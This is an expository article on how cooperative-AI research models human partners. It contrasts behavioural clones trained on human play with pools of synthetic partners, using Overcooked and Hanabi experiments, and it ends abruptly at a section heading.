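# Synthetic and Human-Derived Models of Human Behaviour in Cooperative AI

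## Why cooperative AI needs models of people

Cooperative AI is AI research that helps individuals, both humans and machines, to improve their joint welfare. This definition comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which largely set the field's scope. Dafoe and colleagues take the parties' preferences as given. AI alignment, by contrast, tries to make a machine's goals match what its owner intends, so it concerns one person and the machine that serves them. Cooperative AI deals mainly with several parties whose interests all count, such as drivers at a busy junction or states preparing for a pandemic.

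Some of these situations are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. Many more are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two options and rank the results, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet machine learning had become famous for chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Dafoe and colleagues wanted to correct this imbalance. Their paper led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The foundation's recent interests extend well beyond pairs of players. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a funding call it issued jointly with Google DeepMind and others, is about agents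 that different actors deploy on shared digital infrastructure.

Dafoe and colleagues put understanding first among the capabilities that cooperation requires, which includes the ability to predict what others will do. In their example, self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with human drivers, who can assert themselves in ways as slight as inching forward at an intersection. A developer who wants a car, or any other agent, to cope with such habits has to expose it to them somehow.

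### The shortage of human play

Agents of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. This takes a great deal of experience. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a simple two-player cooking game and gave each one a billion steps of play. Their human participants played 300 steps a minute. At that rate, a person would have to play without a break for more than six years to partner a single agent through its training. The paper's proposed method also needed 32 practice partners, each trained for the same number of steps.

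By comparison, the 114 participants in the study's trial with people each played 20 one-minute games, for a total of 38 hours, less than a thousandth of the play in one training run. Participants earned $10.74 on average. At the same pay per minute of play, a human partner for a billion steps would cost about $1.8 million.

Faster simulators have since widened the gap. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained each agent for three billion steps at around 30,000 steps a second, which is little more than a day of computing. They then recruited 73 people to play 200 steps with each agent, an amount of play the simulator produces in half a second.

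The same shortage affects testing, though less severely, because a team comparing many versions of an agent cannot test them all with people. Strouse and colleagues first paired their agents with other programs, as a "cheap proxy" for people, and used the scores to choose which agents to test with humans.

### Partner in training, partner in testing, predictor in use

A human model is any program that predicts or produces a person's behaviour and that researchers use in place of that person. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) uses such models in three different ways within one study, which helps distinguish them.

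They recorded pairs of people playing the cooking game, about 18,000 steps for each kitchen, and divided the recordings into two sets. They fitted a model to each set by behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy from recorded actions. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Here the model is an ordinary classifier that takes a description of the kitchen (where the other player stands, how far away the nearest onion is) and learns to give a high probability to the move that the person made.

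Carroll and colleagues used one of the two cloned models as a training partner. They built it into the game, treating its moves as part of the kitchen's mechanics, and trained a reinforcement learning agent with it. They kept the other model out of training and used it as a test partner, or proxy human, because an agent tested with its own training partner may score well because it has learned that model's quirks.

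In the remaining use, the agent consults the model while acting to predict what the person will do. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves before making one, and had it use the cloned model to predict the human's move at each step. Unlike a training partner, which is needed only before the agent is in use, the predictor runs while a person is playing, so a wrong prediction can immediately lead to a wrong move.

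The predictor can be part of the agent itself. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish explicit predictions, such as a planner's, from those implicit in a policy that has adapted to others' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' agent falls between the two. It is trained to predict the game's next state as well as choose its own move, and it can predict that state well only if it anticipates what its partner will do. It predicted human participants' movements better than chance, although it was trained without human data.

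When a human model serves as a test partner, its errors distort researchers' judgement of which agent is best. This use therefore depends on validity, the degree to which results obtained with a human model hold for the people it represents. Some experiments now use human models as both the agent being tested and its partner. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), for instance, presents imitation agents as "in silico human surrogates" and scores them in the cooking game by pairing them with human proxy models.

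### What a partner's mistake costs

Programs reached superhuman play in chess and Go by practising against themselves, with no model of a human opponent. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why the same method can fail in cooperation.

In the competitive game, the AI moves first and the human then tries to minimise the AI's payoff. The AI assumes the human will play perfectly, so it goes right, expecting the human to reply with left and leave it with 3. The human goes right by mistake, and the AI receives 7. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the strategy that is best against a perfect opponent guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, so mistakes by the opponent cannot push the AI below that minimum. A model of the opponent's weaknesses might win the AI more, but it does not need one to secure the minimum.

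In the common-payoff game, both players want the highest payoff. The AI goes left because this yields 8 if the human makes the matching move. But the human also goes left, and both receive 1, the worst result in the game. The AI's plan is optimal for the partner it assumed, but it doesn't guarantee more than 1 if the human acts differently.

A small addition to the published example shows what a human model contributes. Suppose that the AI can also take a safe option, worth 4 whatever the human does, and let *p* be the chance that the human coordinates. Relying on the human is then worth, on average,

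8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 7*p*,

which exceeds 4 only if *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The rules of the game do not fix *p*. It is a fact about people, and the best action depends on it.

An AI that assumes a perfect partner sets *p* at 1 and always relies on the human. With a person who coordinates one time in ten, it averages 1.7 points when it could have had 4. Too much caution can lead to a larger loss, since an AI that plays safe with a person who would coordinate nine times in ten gives up 3.3 points a game. The model does not have to be exact, though. One that puts *p* at 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 leads to the same choice as a perfect model, and errors close to the threshold lose little (if the true value is 0.4, the trusting AI loses 0.2 points). A rather poor predictor of people may therefore still be good enough to act on. How good it must be depends on the payoffs,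 and small losses can add up over the many such choices in a long game.

### Partners who have never met

The human in the common-payoff game made a mistake, but cooperation can also fail when neither side does. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only choose at random, which earns them 0.1 points on average. Suppose instead that matching on one particular lever earns only 0.9 points. Choosing at random among the other nine earns about 0.11 points on average, so both strangers should pull the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one they can both tell apart from the rest.

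Self-play, which trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, leads to a different answer. Write J(π, ρ) for the average total reward when an agent with policy π plays with a partner whose policy is ρ. Self-play trains π to maximise J(π, π). In the lever game, this means settling on any one of the levers worth a full point, and the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment scored 1.0 in training by doing so. But agents from separate training runs settled on different levers, and coordination collapsed when the researchers paired them.

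A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners. It maximises J(π, ρ) with ρ held fixed, or the average of J(π, ρ) over the set. The agent that trained with Carroll and colleagues' cloned human was learning an approximate best response to that clone.

Zero-shot coordination is cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. Hu and colleagues used the term more strictly, for cases where the partner has also prepared to meet strangers and the two share no labels or customs. Most later work applies it to any unfamiliar partner, including people, who do bring customs with them. Hu and colleagues remark that if one could accurately predict how people will act, zero-shot coordination with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. That condition is demanding, because the research they review on predicting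 human decisions deals mostly with single decisions and very small games, which are very different from a shared task where each move changes what the other player sees.

This problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It affects a self-play agent when its partner is a person. It also affects a model cloned from human play, because the recordings cover only the situations that the recorded players reached. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes repeated an action without effect, such as walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps on the same spot.

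### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of the trials that compare these approaches use one game. Carroll and colleagues built it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what is in front of the cook. The pair has to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while they cook, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. (Strouse and colleagues' version has tomatoes for onions.)

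In a typical failure, one soup is ready and another pot still lacks an onion. Given the state of the kitchen, it would be quickest for the human to add the onion while the AI serves the soup. But the human is next to the dishes and plans to serve it. An AI that expects optimal play assumes the human will turn back for an onion, so it keeps heading for a dish and both end up doing the same job.

The five original layouts pose different problems:

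| Layout | The kitchen | What the players have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | How to keep out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms: one has its ingredients near the pots and a distant serving area, the other the reverse | Who should cook and who should serve |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether both go clockwise or both anticlockwise, since otherwise they block each other |
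| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, with ingredients and dishes in one, and the means to cook and serve in the other | How to supply each other, since neither can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter | That passing ingredients over the counter is faster than carrying them round |

Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked, and these five layouts remain the usual test. The game is attractive partly because both players can see the whole kitchen, so any difficulty in coordinating must come from the partner's behaviour and not from hidden information. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing the game.

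The popularity of Overcooked limits what this research can show. The game has two players, one task and a common payoff, so neither player has a reason to bluff, bargain or break a promise. Dafoe and colleagues warned that research on pure common interest would need to be complemented by work in mixed-motive settings, where trust and deception matter, and Overcooked results provide little evidence about those settings. The evidence from human players can also be limited. Zhang and colleagues tested with people in only two of the five layouts.

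### Synthetic and human-derived

A human-derived model is a human model fitted to recorded behaviour of people doing the task, like Carroll and colleagues' clones. A synthetic partner is an artificial agent used as a training or test partner and built without human data from the task, like the 32 self-play agents in Strouse and colleagues' pool. These terms describe where a model's behaviour comes from, not how closely it resembles a person's, because a clone can behave in ways that no person would and a half-trained artificial agent may make mistakes much like a beginner's.

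Neither label covers everything that went into an experiment. Carroll and colleagues' human-derived models included a hand-written rule for getting unstuck. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents without human data but used it in choosing the number of training partners. They settled on 32 after comparing pools of 4 to 128 by how well the resulting agents scored with a proxy human cloned from recorded play.

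Language models make the distinction between synthetic and human-derived models even less clear. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text written by people, and developers can instruct it to act as a customer, a student or a fellow player. One common example is the user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. It usually has not learned from records of people doing the task in question, so it is strictly synthetic under the definitions, even though almost everything it draws on came from people.

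## The case for learning the model from human play

The debate over human data in cooperative AI largely began with the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues. They argued that an agent trained only with copies of itself encounters one way of doing the task, carried out at full speed. People hesitate, get in the way and bring their own conventions, and an agent with no experience of this will misjudge what they do next. In a shared task, unlike a contest, such misjudgements can ruin the result.

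Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem of conventions with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This convention worked well between the agents, but no person would immediately guess it. Mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that those agents contributed individual skill and did not need to coordinate closely with their human teammates.

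The second part of the argument is that even a crude model of people helps. Carroll and colleagues used the simplest model they could, reasoning that if a naive model already beats the assumption of an optimal partner, more sophisticated ones will too. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) restated the case for human data after other researchers had claimed to manage without it. They argue that people fall short of optimal play in ways that are hard to write down in advance, so where those details matter, an agent has to learn them from records of real behaviour.

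### From recordings to a trained partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. After discarding incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had about 16 pairs for a typical kitchen, with 12 for Forced Coordination and 17 for Asymmetric Advantages. They randomly divided the games into two halves and separated each game into two records, one for each cook.

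The training partner was cloned from one half of the human play data, and the proxy human from the other half. Each clone is a small neural network that takes 64 hand-chosen numbers as input, such as the distances to the nearest onion, the nearest dish and the nearest pot at each stage of filling. These features make up for the shortage of data, because a network that is given the position of the nearest onion does not have to learn to find it.

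The researchers trained five clones from each half and chose one from each set of five by hand, looking for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner. A clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, and they wanted the training partner to fall short of the proxy in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues then trained a reinforcement learning agent with the first clone. Agents that played with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work and never learned to cook. The researchers therefore started training in self-play and gradually phased it out until the agent played only with the clone. In Cramped Room, this transition lasted from step 500,000 to step 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need the initial self-play, since neither player can earn anything there without the other.

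Let *b* be the training clone, *h* the proxy human and J(π, ρ), as before, the average reward of policy π with partner ρ. Self-play maximises J(π, π), while the agent trained with the clone maximises J(π, *b*). Carroll and colleagues scored both agents on J(π, *h*), and also trained a "gold standard" agent to maximise J(π, *h*) directly.

### Scores with the proxy human

The comparison included two further players. One came from population-based training, in which agents (three in this case) practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The other was the training clone, which the researchers used as the AI player. Each pairing played 100 games of 400 steps.

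The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners of their own kind but far lower with the proxy human, where they struggled even to match the clone's score. The agent trained with the clone scored much higher with the proxy human than either of them, and came closer to the gold standard.

The gold standard matters because a slow partner lowers anyone's score. Write *s* for the self-play agent and *g* for the gold-standard agent. The self-play agent's drop in score when it moves from its own copy to the proxy is

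J(*s*, *s*) − J(*s*, *h*) = [J(*s*, *s*) − J(*g*, *h*)] + [J(*g*, *h*) − J(*s*, *h*)].

The first bracket is the loss from having a slower partner, which even an agent trained with that exact partner incurs. The second is the loss from having trained for the wrong partner, which different training could recover. Carroll and colleagues found this second loss to be substantial, so the proxy's clumsiness alone does not explain the collapse. The remaining gap between the gold standard and the agent trained with the clone reflects the difference between the two clones.

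The two clones probably differed less from each other than either did from a person, because they had the same architecture and features and learned from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their training clone is very likely closer to the proxy than to any real human, so they also tested with people.

### The trial with 60 people

Sixty participants recruited on Mechanical Turk each played all five kitchens with only one type of agent, either a self-play agent, a population-trained agent or the agent trained with the clone. This between-subjects design prevented habits formed with one agent from affecting the score with the next, but it left an average of only 20 people for each type.

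The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the better of its rivals in the other two. Agent type had a significant effect on score (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the agent outscored those trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some cases, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues infer that the agent would also have beaten a pure imitator, because an imitator can rarely do better than the people it imitates, but they did not test the clone itself with participants.

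The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people, unlike the proxy, learned how to get good results from a difficult partner. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers improved their training settings after the trial and updated only the simulations.

The result against self-play is less secure than the one against population-based training. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 41 games that were broken off or idle, or in which the participant mostly watched or obstructed the agent. They removed similar numbers for each agent (15, 11 and 15), so the exclusions do not obviously favour one of them. When these games are included, the difference from self-play narrowly misses significance (p = .06), but the difference from population-based training remains significant. The overall effect falls to F(2,250) = 4.10, which corresponds to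 a p-value of about .02 rather than the value below .01 given in the paper.

The p-values probably also understate the real uncertainty. The number 224 is far larger than the number of participants, so the test counted games as separate observations, even though each person contributed several and one person's games tend to resemble each other.

Carroll and colleagues also used the recorded games to check the argument more directly. They measured the probability each model gave to the moves participants actually made, and penalised low probabilities. The self-play and population-trained agents predicted people poorly, while both clones did reasonably well. The training clone was much worse at predicting participants than at predicting the proxy, yet an agent trained with it was still the better partner, which fits the claim that a rough model can be good enough.

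### Two pots and a circular kitchen

Carroll and colleagues describe two patterns of play that, they speculate, may explain the gain. The first comes from Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots. Self-play agents there came to use only the top pot, while people use both. In a typical failure, the agent waited for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with the clone had practised with a partner that used both pots, and it learned to do the same depending on the situation.

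The second comes from the narrow loop of Coordination Ring. The self-play agents usually worked with only one direction of travel for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so they and the agents often collided, and kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone was more flexible. When it carried a dish to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was standing in it, but when it carried onions, it tended to follow the direction the person had chosen.

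Zhang and colleagues trained several self-play agents separately and placed each at the same spot in Coordination Ring with an onion in hand. Some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. As with the levers in Hu and colleagues' game, the choice was arbitrary and depended on the training run.

The agent learned useful behaviour from the clone in these two kitchens, but that behaviour was not obviously specific to humans. The agent could have learned it from any partners that used both pots and walked in both directions, and Carroll and colleagues consider the possibility that it benefited from variety rather than human likeness.

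### How clones go wrong

A behavioural clone's mistakes can lead to more mistakes, a weakness that specialists in imitation learning had analysed years before. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the examples it will see next, but each move a clone makes changes the situation it faces. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how errors then build up. Suppose that a clone makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that people reach, and that a game lasts *T* steps. If mistakes did not affect later play, the expected number would be *T*ε. In the worst case, though, a single mistake leads to a situation that the recordings do not cover, and every later move is wrong as well. Each of the *T* steps then has a chance ε of spoiling up to *T* moves, so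 the expected number of mistakes is bounded by *T*²ε.

In a 400-step game with one mistake in every thousand moves, the first formula gives 0.4 mistakes and the second gives 160. Most errors in a kitchen are much less serious than the second figure implies, since a cook who steps the wrong way can usually turn round. The clones that needed a hand-written rule to get unstuck are closer to the worst case. Similar breakdowns seem to happen in Hanabi. In the three-player games of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), teams that included cloned players had mean scores well below their medians, which indicates that a minority of games went very badly.

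Even with the rule, the clones' performance varied between kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, pairs of clones scored well below human pairs. Training with a clone also brought no clear advantage with real people in these kitchens, which Carroll and colleagues attributed to the poor models. A clone with a respectable score can also be incomplete. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones' games with the original human recordings in three kitchens, including Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and found that the clones did not reproduce the full range of human play.

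Much also depended on the 64 hand-chosen features. Yang and colleagues wanted a clone that would work in any kitchen. Nobody could design such features for every kitchen, so they gave the clone the complete state of the game, 910 numbers in all. They trained it on games played in 20 layouts by a simulated person, a program with settings partly fitted to human data. In new layouts, a pair of these clones never delivered a soup. An agent trained with the clone then did worse when paired with the simulated person than a self-play agent trained without a human model.

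The clone's prediction error had not revealed this problem. People spend more than half of their steps waiting, because the game runs faster than they can act, and the clone achieved a low error largely by predicting even more waiting. Yang and colleagues then trained a copy of a skilled self-play agent's network on the same data, so that it only had to learn how people differ from good players. The prediction error hardly changed, but the new clones delivered soups, and agents trained with them got the best scores in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. The simulated person also replaced the human in the tests, so it is still unknown whether real players would benefit. Even so, the first clone's failure weakens the inference that if a naive model helps, a more sophisticated one will help more. A more flexible model needs more data, and with too little it can be worse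 than no human model.

Planning exposed another weakness. Carroll and colleagues' planner did well when its predictor was the exact proxy it would play with, but with the training clone as predictor it scored far lower and lost its advantage over a planner that assumed an optimal partner. They had removed all randomness from both players to keep the search manageable, so a pair that returned to an earlier position repeated the same moves, often until time ran out. The reinforcement learning agent used an equally inaccurate clone and did not have this problem, so how good a human model needs to be depends heavily on how the agent uses it.

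### New recordings for each new agent

To correct the errors that distribution shift causes, Carroll and colleagues proposed periodically having people play with the current agent, adding these games to the data, and retraining the human model and then the agent. The data would then include situations that arise when a person plays with this agent but may never arise in games between two people.

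The idea comes from DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method introduced by Ross and colleagues. It starts with an ordinary clone. The clone then acts by itself, and an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, in effect deciding whether they agree with the clone's action and, if not, what it should have done (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The clone retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, the number of mistakes made by some version of the clone grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*², provided that the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further loss.

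A robotics experiment shows that the source of the data can matter more than the amount. *DreamVLA* (2026) applied DAgger to a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, starting with 200 demonstrations and adding 200 in each of three rounds. A control version received 800 ordinary demonstrations from the start.

| Task | 200 demonstrations | 800 ordinary demonstrations | 800 after three rounds of DAgger |
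|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Second | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| Third | 59% | 57% | 69% |
| Fourth | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Quadrupling the ordinary data made almost no difference to the success rate. However, the robot was learning to do a task, not to predict a human partner.

Unlike DAgger, Carroll and colleagues' version would have people play the game themselves, so the new data would cover situations that the agent creates, but not necessarily those that the clone's own actions lead to. Two clones that block each other would still lack examples of how to get free, unless someone also showed people those positions and asked what they would do.

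*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) comes closest to the remedy. The team trained an agent to imitate people, using recordings of them giving each other tasks in a simulated house, and then recorded people giving tasks to the agent. In some of these new sessions, a second person watched and took over when the agent was failing. Raters made more than five million marks identifying moments of progress and error. But the team used the marks to train a reward model, which scores the agent's behaviour, and did not use the new sessions primarily to improve a model of the human. During further training, the team mostly replayed the human's recorded instructions step by step, so the simulated human could not answer a question or react to a mistake. The resulting agent succeeded about 92 per cent as often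 as people in the same role.

No known published study retrains the human model on play with each new version of the agent. Cost alone does not seem to explain this, since Carroll and colleagues already had recordings from their own trial of people playing with three kinds of agent. They used these to check their models' predictions and report no retraining. Later work has mostly extended or reused the original kind of data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) added four kitchens with 28 to 31 games each, all between two people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used the agent trained with a clone as the baseline for learning from human data. Zhang and colleagues built their proxy humans in 2026 from the 2019 recordings, in which people played only with one another.

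## The case for training on many artificial partners

Carroll and colleagues' agent improved after practising with a model that imitated human play, but it may have gained from the variety in the model's play rather than its likeness to a person. The case for artificial partners builds on this possibility. If variety is what matters, no single partner has to resemble a person. The partners only need to be varied enough together that the agent has practised with something similar to whatever a person does.

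Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, express this as a score for a pool of partners *D*:

S(*D*) = the average, over people *h*, of the highest J(ρ, *h*) that any partner ρ in *D* achieves.

For each person, the score counts only the pool member that plays best with them. In a narrow circular kitchen, a pool of one clockwise and one anticlockwise player can score well, even though each player would constantly collide with half the people. An agent trained with a good pool must still work out during a game which kind of partner it has, usually by remembering what the partner has done so far.

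Training on artificial partners saves the cost of collecting human play data and avoids the potential privacy problems that Strouse and colleagues mention. Developers can produce a pool of partners for each new task without recruiting anyone.

### One agent, relabelled

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed for their lever game, creates variety from a single agent. It relies on symmetries, which are ways to relabel a game without changing its rules or rewards.

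Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve to their own left, swerve to their own right, or brake. They earn 1 point if both go left or both go right, 0.8 if both brake and edge past each other, and nothing otherwise. Swapping left and right leaves braking and all the rewards unchanged.

Let *l*, *r* and *b* be the probabilities that an agent goes left, goes right or brakes. With an exact copy of itself, it earns on average

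*l*² + *r*² + 0.8*b*².

This is highest, at 1, when the agent always goes left or always goes right. Self-play settles on one of these, and which one is a matter of chance. Other-Play instead pairs the agent with a copy that sees the mirror image half the time. With a mirrored copy, the agent's left matches the copy's right, so the average reward is 2*lr* + 0.8*b*². Averaging the two cases gives

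½(*l* + *r*)² + 0.8*b*².

An agent that always swerves now earns 0.5, however it divides its swerves between left and right, while one that always brakes earns 0.8. The agent therefore learns to brake, and two agents from separate training runs will get past each other. In general, Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all the known symmetries φ, where φ(π) is the agent's policy π with the labels changed.

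The colours in Hanabi are symmetric, since swapping red and blue throughout the deck does not change the game. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, gives each player its own random relabelling of the colours in every training game. Their basic self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32. For self-play agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable, it raised that score from 17.65 to 22.07.

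Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. Other-Play scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons between games that used the same deck, and tied in two (p = .004). The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so doing well with unfamiliar agents of the same design is weak evidence that an agent will do well with people.

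Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries, and that finding them automatically is computationally hard. They instead trained a hierarchy of agents, each to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and obtained competitive scores, including with a human-like bot.

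Even with the right symmetries, Other-Play can leave more than one solution. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which two players choose levers twice, see each other's first choice, and lose a point whenever they fail to match. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat that choice or both switch to the other lever. Both rules work however the levers are labelled, so both are optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches. Similarly, in Hanabi, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that treats all colours alike but that no newcomer could guess.

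### Thirty-two partners at three levels of skill

Strouse and colleagues' method, Fictitious Co-Play, relies on separate self-play runs settling on different conventions by chance, and does not require known symmetries. They trained 32 agents in self-play, identical except for the random starting values of their networks. They saved a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps and kept three of each agent's 100 checkpoints: the untrained agent, the finished agent, and the one whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. This produced 96 partners from 32 training runs.

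Strouse and colleagues then trained a new agent as an approximate best response to the whole pool, drawing its partner at random for each game. The partners do not learn during this stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them. In population play, by contrast, all the agents learn together. They argue that in common-payoff games, agents that learn together tend to end up playing the same way, which removes the variety that a population should provide.

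Their trial had 114 participants. In each of the five kitchens, they played four games, each with a different agent, and after every second game they compared their last two partners. Because each person met agents from every training method, differences in skill between participants mattered less than in Carroll and colleagues' trial. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a cloned human (p < .001 for each). In each kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others.

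Participants also preferred it to each alternative, but the evidence for this is less consistent. The preference was clear over the self-play agent (p < .001) but only just reached significance over the agent trained with a clone (p = .047). That clone had also learned from a small set of recordings, so the comparison does not show that artificial partners are better than human data in general. Scores also did not always predict preferences. Participants preferred the agent trained with a clone to the population-play agent (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries.

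The agent's behaviour suggests why it did well. In kitchens with two pots, it split its work between them about 55 to 45, close to the human participants' split, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked it less often. Carroll and colleagues' agent had picked up similar abilities from a clone, but this agent learned them without any human play in its training.

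### Why beginners belong in the pool

Strouse and colleagues also trained versions of the agent without the untrained and half-trained partners, and versions whose partners had networks of different sizes and kinds. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in games of 540 steps.

| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Full method plus varied networks | Finished partners with varied networks |
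|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained (random) agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the weaker partners, deliveries with the proxy human fell by more than half, and deliveries with a random partner fell almost to zero. The full pool contains untrained agents much like the random partners in the test, which partly explains the result with random partners. This similarity does not explain the results with the proxy human or with real participants (p < .001). Varying the partners' networks helped only when the weaker partners were missing.

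Researchers originally trained many agents to cover different conventions, but differences in skill turned out to matter a great deal too. People stand still for much of a game, which skilled self-play agents almost never do. An agent trained only with skilled partners therefore has no experience of a cook who does nothing for several seconds. Including untrained networks among its partners gives it plenty of that experience.

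### A bonus for unusual actions

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the differences between its partners to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward them. Let π̄ be the average policy of the population, which gives each action the mean of the probabilities that the agents assign to it. During training, each agent receives the game's reward plus a bonus of

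−α log π̄(*a* | *s*)

for taking action *a* in situation *s*, where α sets the weight of the bonus. An action that the population rarely takes has a low average probability and so earns a large bonus. This pushes up the entropy of the average policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices.

If two agents at a junction in a circular kitchen both always go clockwise, the entropy of their average policy is zero. If one always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, their average policy is evenly split and the entropy is at its maximum. But the entropy is equally high if both agents choose either direction with equal probability, so the bonus alone does not distinguish two different conventions from one random policy. The game's reward has to rule out the random agents, because an agent that cannot predict its own copy will keep bumping into it. Some randomness evidently remains,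 since one of the agents that Zhao and colleagues trained in this way drops onions in arbitrary places.

Zhao and colleagues train their final agent more often with the partners it finds difficult. If it trained equally with every partner, it could earn a high average score by doing well with cooperative partners and neglecting the rest. The uneven sampling moves training towards maximising the agent's score with its worst partner. Zhao and colleagues prove that if some partner in the pool behaves almost exactly as a given person does, maximising this score also guarantees a minimum score with that person. The proof does not provide a way to check whether the pool contains such a partner.

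Zhao and colleagues' method, with a population of five agents, outscored Fictitious Co-Play with a population of ten in all five kitchens when the partner was a proxy human. It also had the highest average score with real people, about the same as two people playing together. For the comparison with real people, Zhao and colleagues reused Carroll and colleagues' results for self-play and population-based training, but collected new results for Fictitious Co-Play. Ten agents is a small population for Fictitious Co-Play, which kept improving up to about 32 agents in Strouse and colleagues' tests.

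*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* later compared Fictitious Co-Play with the entropy method, giving each a pool of 36 policies and the same amount of training. With a proxy human in Coordination Ring, the two methods scored almost the same (161.3 for Fictitious Co-Play and 161.8 for the entropy method, when the agent took the first of the two positions). In Counter Circuit, the entropy method still scored higher, at 108.8 to 95.9. The entropy bonus therefore seems to make small pools more efficient and to help less when the pool is large.

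### Partners who want something else

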